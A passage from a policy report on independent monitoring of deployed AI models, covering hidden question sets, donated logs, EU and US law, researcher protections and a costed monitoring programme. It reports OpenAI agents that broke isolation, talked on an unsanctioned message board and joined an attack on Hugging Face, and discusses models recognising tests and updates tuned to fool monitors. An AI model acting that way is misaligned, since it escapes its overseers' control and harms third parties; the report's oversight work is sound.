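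A model's ability to recognise tests is a smaller problem for a monitor that only checks whether the system has changed. An update can shift the probabilities behind a model's reply to the prompt "x" even if the model recognises the prompt as a test.

### Updates tuned to pass

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a *concealed update*, in which a provider changes a system and then tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions a monitor is likely to ask. The provider could learn those questions from public benchmarks or its own request logs. Volkswagen's software exploited the same predictability by recognising the official emissions test. Asking the same questions more often would not reveal the change, because the provider has preserved those answers.

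Ristea and Mavroudis present this as a threat to plan for and do not describe any provider doing it. A milder version could happen without intent to deceive, if a monitor's published questions end up in the next model's training data.

An outside monitor of AI should use both public and private questions. Anyone can repeat the public part of the check, while the monitor keeps the private questions secret and replaces them over time. If the answers to the private questions shift while the answers to the public ones stay the same, the provider may have adapted the system to the public set. The monitor should write all the questions together and assign them to the two sets at random. Otherwise, the private answers might shift more only because those questions cover subjects that an update affected more.

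A private question is fully secret only until the monitor first asks it, because the provider then has a copy. Replacing all the questions at once would interrupt the record, so the monitor could replace a quarter of the private set every three months. Each question would then last a year, and three-quarters of the set would carry over at each change. The monitor could also publish a hash of each question in advance and release the question when retiring it. Readers could then check that nobody had chosen the questions after seeing the answers.

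### Ordinary accounts and donated logs

Secret questions are of little use if the provider can recognise who is asking. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the monitor's requests blend in with normal traffic. The monitor would therefore need to pay for subscriptions and maintain many accounts, with the chatbot's memory turned off where possible.

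Users can instead donate logs of their own work, which contain no test for the model to recognise. The logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions were very detailed, but such records are hard to interpret when the user's work changes too. Donors may not be typical, since people annoyed with a product have more reason to volunteer. Their logs may also contain other people's private information, which somebody has to remove before publication.

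Donated logs may be most useful as a source of realistic questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use of GPT-5.2 with real conversations and traditional tests. On three measures of how often the model recognized a test, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in traditional tests were much further off. But a conversation that began with a different model can still look odd. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the latest messages in real conversations, the original model's style still affected how real the conversations seemed. Logs from the model under test, or a closely related one, are therefore the best starting point.

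### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator inside a company can see changes to system prompts and routing, and can study models the public hasn't used. METR did such work after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have learned this by querying a public endpoint, because the agents were working in an internal OpenAI evaluation.

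But access for one investigation does not provide a baseline. To tell whether such behaviour is becoming more common, METR would need comparable records from before and after the incident. Evaluators working inside a company may also have to accept limits on what they publish, as METR did when Anthropic removed confidential evidence from its October report.

### What the law provides

Existing laws mostly make companies monitor themselves, though European regulators can now demand a close look.

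| Law or bill | Who measures | Who sees the data | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The provider, and regulators who ask | No duty to publish monitoring data |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider, or the AI Office and its experts during an evaluation | The provider and those evaluators | The Commission, within secrecy rules |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer; the state receives incident reports | The developer |
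| US FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | The developer and independent auditors | The developer and auditors | The developer, in transparency reports |

The AI Act's rule on monitoring after release covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider, but not necessarily anyone else, judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

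The EU has also postponed those requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it has postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that the amending law on EUR-Lex describes as voluntary. Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty as already in force for some product-related systems, although the requirements that their providers are supposed to check compliance with will not apply for almost two more years.

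The models behind chatbots and coding tools fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Providers of new models have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter, for the most advanced models, calls for independent outside evaluations. A company can skip these if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already found to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

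The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when other information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a risk to the whole EU. However, the office has no duty to keep a continuous record.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the computers that run it, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it much harder to tune a model to their questions.

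For many AI products that companies build on their own models, the office can also inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and appoint outside auditors. It must publish its decisions when it finds that a company has broken the rules.

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess serious risks and, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Many of the changes in this report's case studies, such as a lower default reasoning level or a new limit on answer length, might not count as substantial.

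Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 4 December 2026 there was a revised version and two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Those evaluators would see far more than an outsider can, but the public would learn only what the regulator chose or had to release. As outlined, none of the three bills gives independent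 researchers a general right to test models and publish the results.

### Terms of use and protection for researchers

Without such a right, most outside monitors depend on the provider's terms of use, which commonly forbid automating a consumer app, getting around usage limits or trying to defeat safeguards. These rules help stop fraud and mass copying, but a monitor may have to do some of what they forbid. A company could also use the rules to shut out a critic, and a researcher who fears losing access may decide not to publish.

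In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

Signatories to the European Code of Practice promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not, for example, disrupt the service or misuse people's data. A signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is a good model for a wider rule, but it covers only research on the most serious risks, so someone who tracks whether a coding tool has become careless might not qualify. It also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed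 the Code.

### Who could do the monitoring

Several kinds of organisation already do part of the work:

| Organisation | Main funding | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes in the US and UK | Public budgets | Mostly voluntary agreements with companies | Subject to those agreements and government policy |
| EU AI Office | Public budget, with some costs recovered from rule-breakers | Legal powers | Must publish some decisions, but protects trade secrets |
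| METR | Mostly donations | Public models, plus whatever companies grant | Free for public models, negotiated for inside work |
| Academic projects | Grants, sometimes with credits from AI companies | Usually the public API | Free |
| Paid auditors | Usually the company they audit | Set by contract | Set by contract |

A government institute is well placed to handle dangerous information, but it can be short of staff or change direction after an election. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule requiring assessment before release would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

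Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, calls for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, because he says the technology changes faster than the law. Competition could produce better methods, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose and pay their own. A public body could avoid this by assigning the verifiers and collecting the fees.

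The EU's test of independence for outside experts is a useful starting point. The Commission must weigh shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. This is sensible, because a strict ban could exclude most of the people who have worked with the newest models.

No organisation in the table combines secure funding, guaranteed access and full freedom to publish. For routine monitoring, freedom to publish matters most, because ordinary paid access is enough to detect many changes. Questions about unreleased models require inside access, which a government body with legal powers is better placed to get. It makes sense to have both a monitor that is free to publish and a government body with inside access, for the same reason that Scripps and NOAA both measure carbon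 dioxide at Mauna Loa.

### Objections to outside monitoring

Security is the most serious objection to inside access. Thieves could target each additional person who can reach a model's weights, and a published list of questions that defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But a monitor can detect most behaviour drift without using the weights or dangerous questions. It can track how often a model refuses a class of request and publish the rate, while withholding the wording of the requests. For deeper access, the EU rules require the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert.

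Companies also worry about trade secrets. Outside tests of a public endpoint reveal little that a paying customer could not learn, but inside work could expose details of training methods that would help a competitor. A company may reasonably remove such details from a report, but it should not be the only judge of what counts as a secret. A third party bound by confidentiality could review each deletion and say publicly whether the remaining text still supports the conclusions.

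False alarms can unfairly damage a company, as the BridgeMind claim about Claude could have done. A permanent monitor that checked 100 endpoints every hour would run 876,000 checks a year, and if one in 10,000 raised a false alarm, there would be about 88 a year. If a second, independent check had to agree, chance errors would cause only about one false alarm a century. But a failed machine could affect both checks, so the monitor should at first report only that the answers have changed. Before saying that a system has become worse, it can give the provider a few days to comment, but not a veto.

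Monitoring is useful even though users often notice important changes first, because users cannot easily measure the size of a change or show when it began. Queries are now so cheap that salaries would be most of the cost of monitoring.

### A minimal permanent programme

The following sketch describes a small programme that monitors widely used models and products from outside. The costs of the hourly checks come from published research, and the other costs are rough assumptions.

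| Work | Scale | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly checks for any change | 100 endpoints, half of them with log probabilities | $120 |
| Weekly question panel | 20 models, 2,000 answers each a week, at 2 cents an answer | $42,000 |
| Weekly product tasks | 5 products, 50 tasks each, at $5 a task | $65,000 |
| Reference models and archive | 3 unchanged open models and two copies of all data | $40,000 |
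| New questions and human grading | Quarterly replacements and regular spot checks | $60,000 |
| Staff | 4 people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $800,000 |
| Legal advice and an outside audit | | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $1.06 million** |

The hourly checks would use the log probability method, which Chauvin and colleagues priced at $0.14 a year per endpoint, and the $2.20 method for endpoints that return only text. Any confirmed change would trigger the full question panel immediately. These methods work badly on some models that reason before answering, so the weekly panel would have to cover those models even when the hourly checks found no change.

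The monitor would ask every model each of the panel's 500 questions, 400 public and 100 private, four times a week. The questions would cover accuracy, refusals, flattery and the handling of risky requests. If a model normally passes 70% of the time, a planned comparison of one week with another would usually detect a fall of about four percentage points. Detecting smaller changes would take longer. The monitor would also put the same questions to the three unchanged reference models to check its own software.

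The product tasks would run through ordinary subscriptions. Some would include a pause of more than an hour, because one fault in Claude Code appeared only after a break. With 50 tasks a week, the programme could detect only large failures quickly. It could also accept donated logs as evidence, with the donors' permission and private details removed.

For each question asked, the archive would hold the question, the full text of the answer, any log probabilities, the time, the settings, the software version and the type of account. The panel would produce about two million answers a year, which at 10 kilobytes each would need only about 20 gigabytes, so there would be no good reason to throw any away. Two institutions in different countries could each keep a copy. The programme would publish the public questions and their results every week, and the private questions as it retired them.

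The total is not far above the $700,000 a year that Scripps was receiving for its carbon dioxide programme in 2010. Short grants would expose the monitor to the same repeated funding crises. An endowment of about $26 million could cover the cost indefinitely if it earned 4% a year after inflation. Governments could instead charge the five largest developers about $210,000 each and have a public body pass the money on under a fixed formula, so that no developer could stop paying because it disliked a result. EU law already lets the AI Office recover the costs of supervision from companies that break the rules. Combining an endowment, a levy and research grants would be safer than relying on any one alone, especially with a year's costs in reserve.

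If the programme had only $150,000 a year, a half-time engineer could still run the hourly checks and weekly panel and store the answers. The programme would lose the product tasks and much of the analysis, but researchers could do that analysis later from the stored answers, even after the companies had withdrawn the models.
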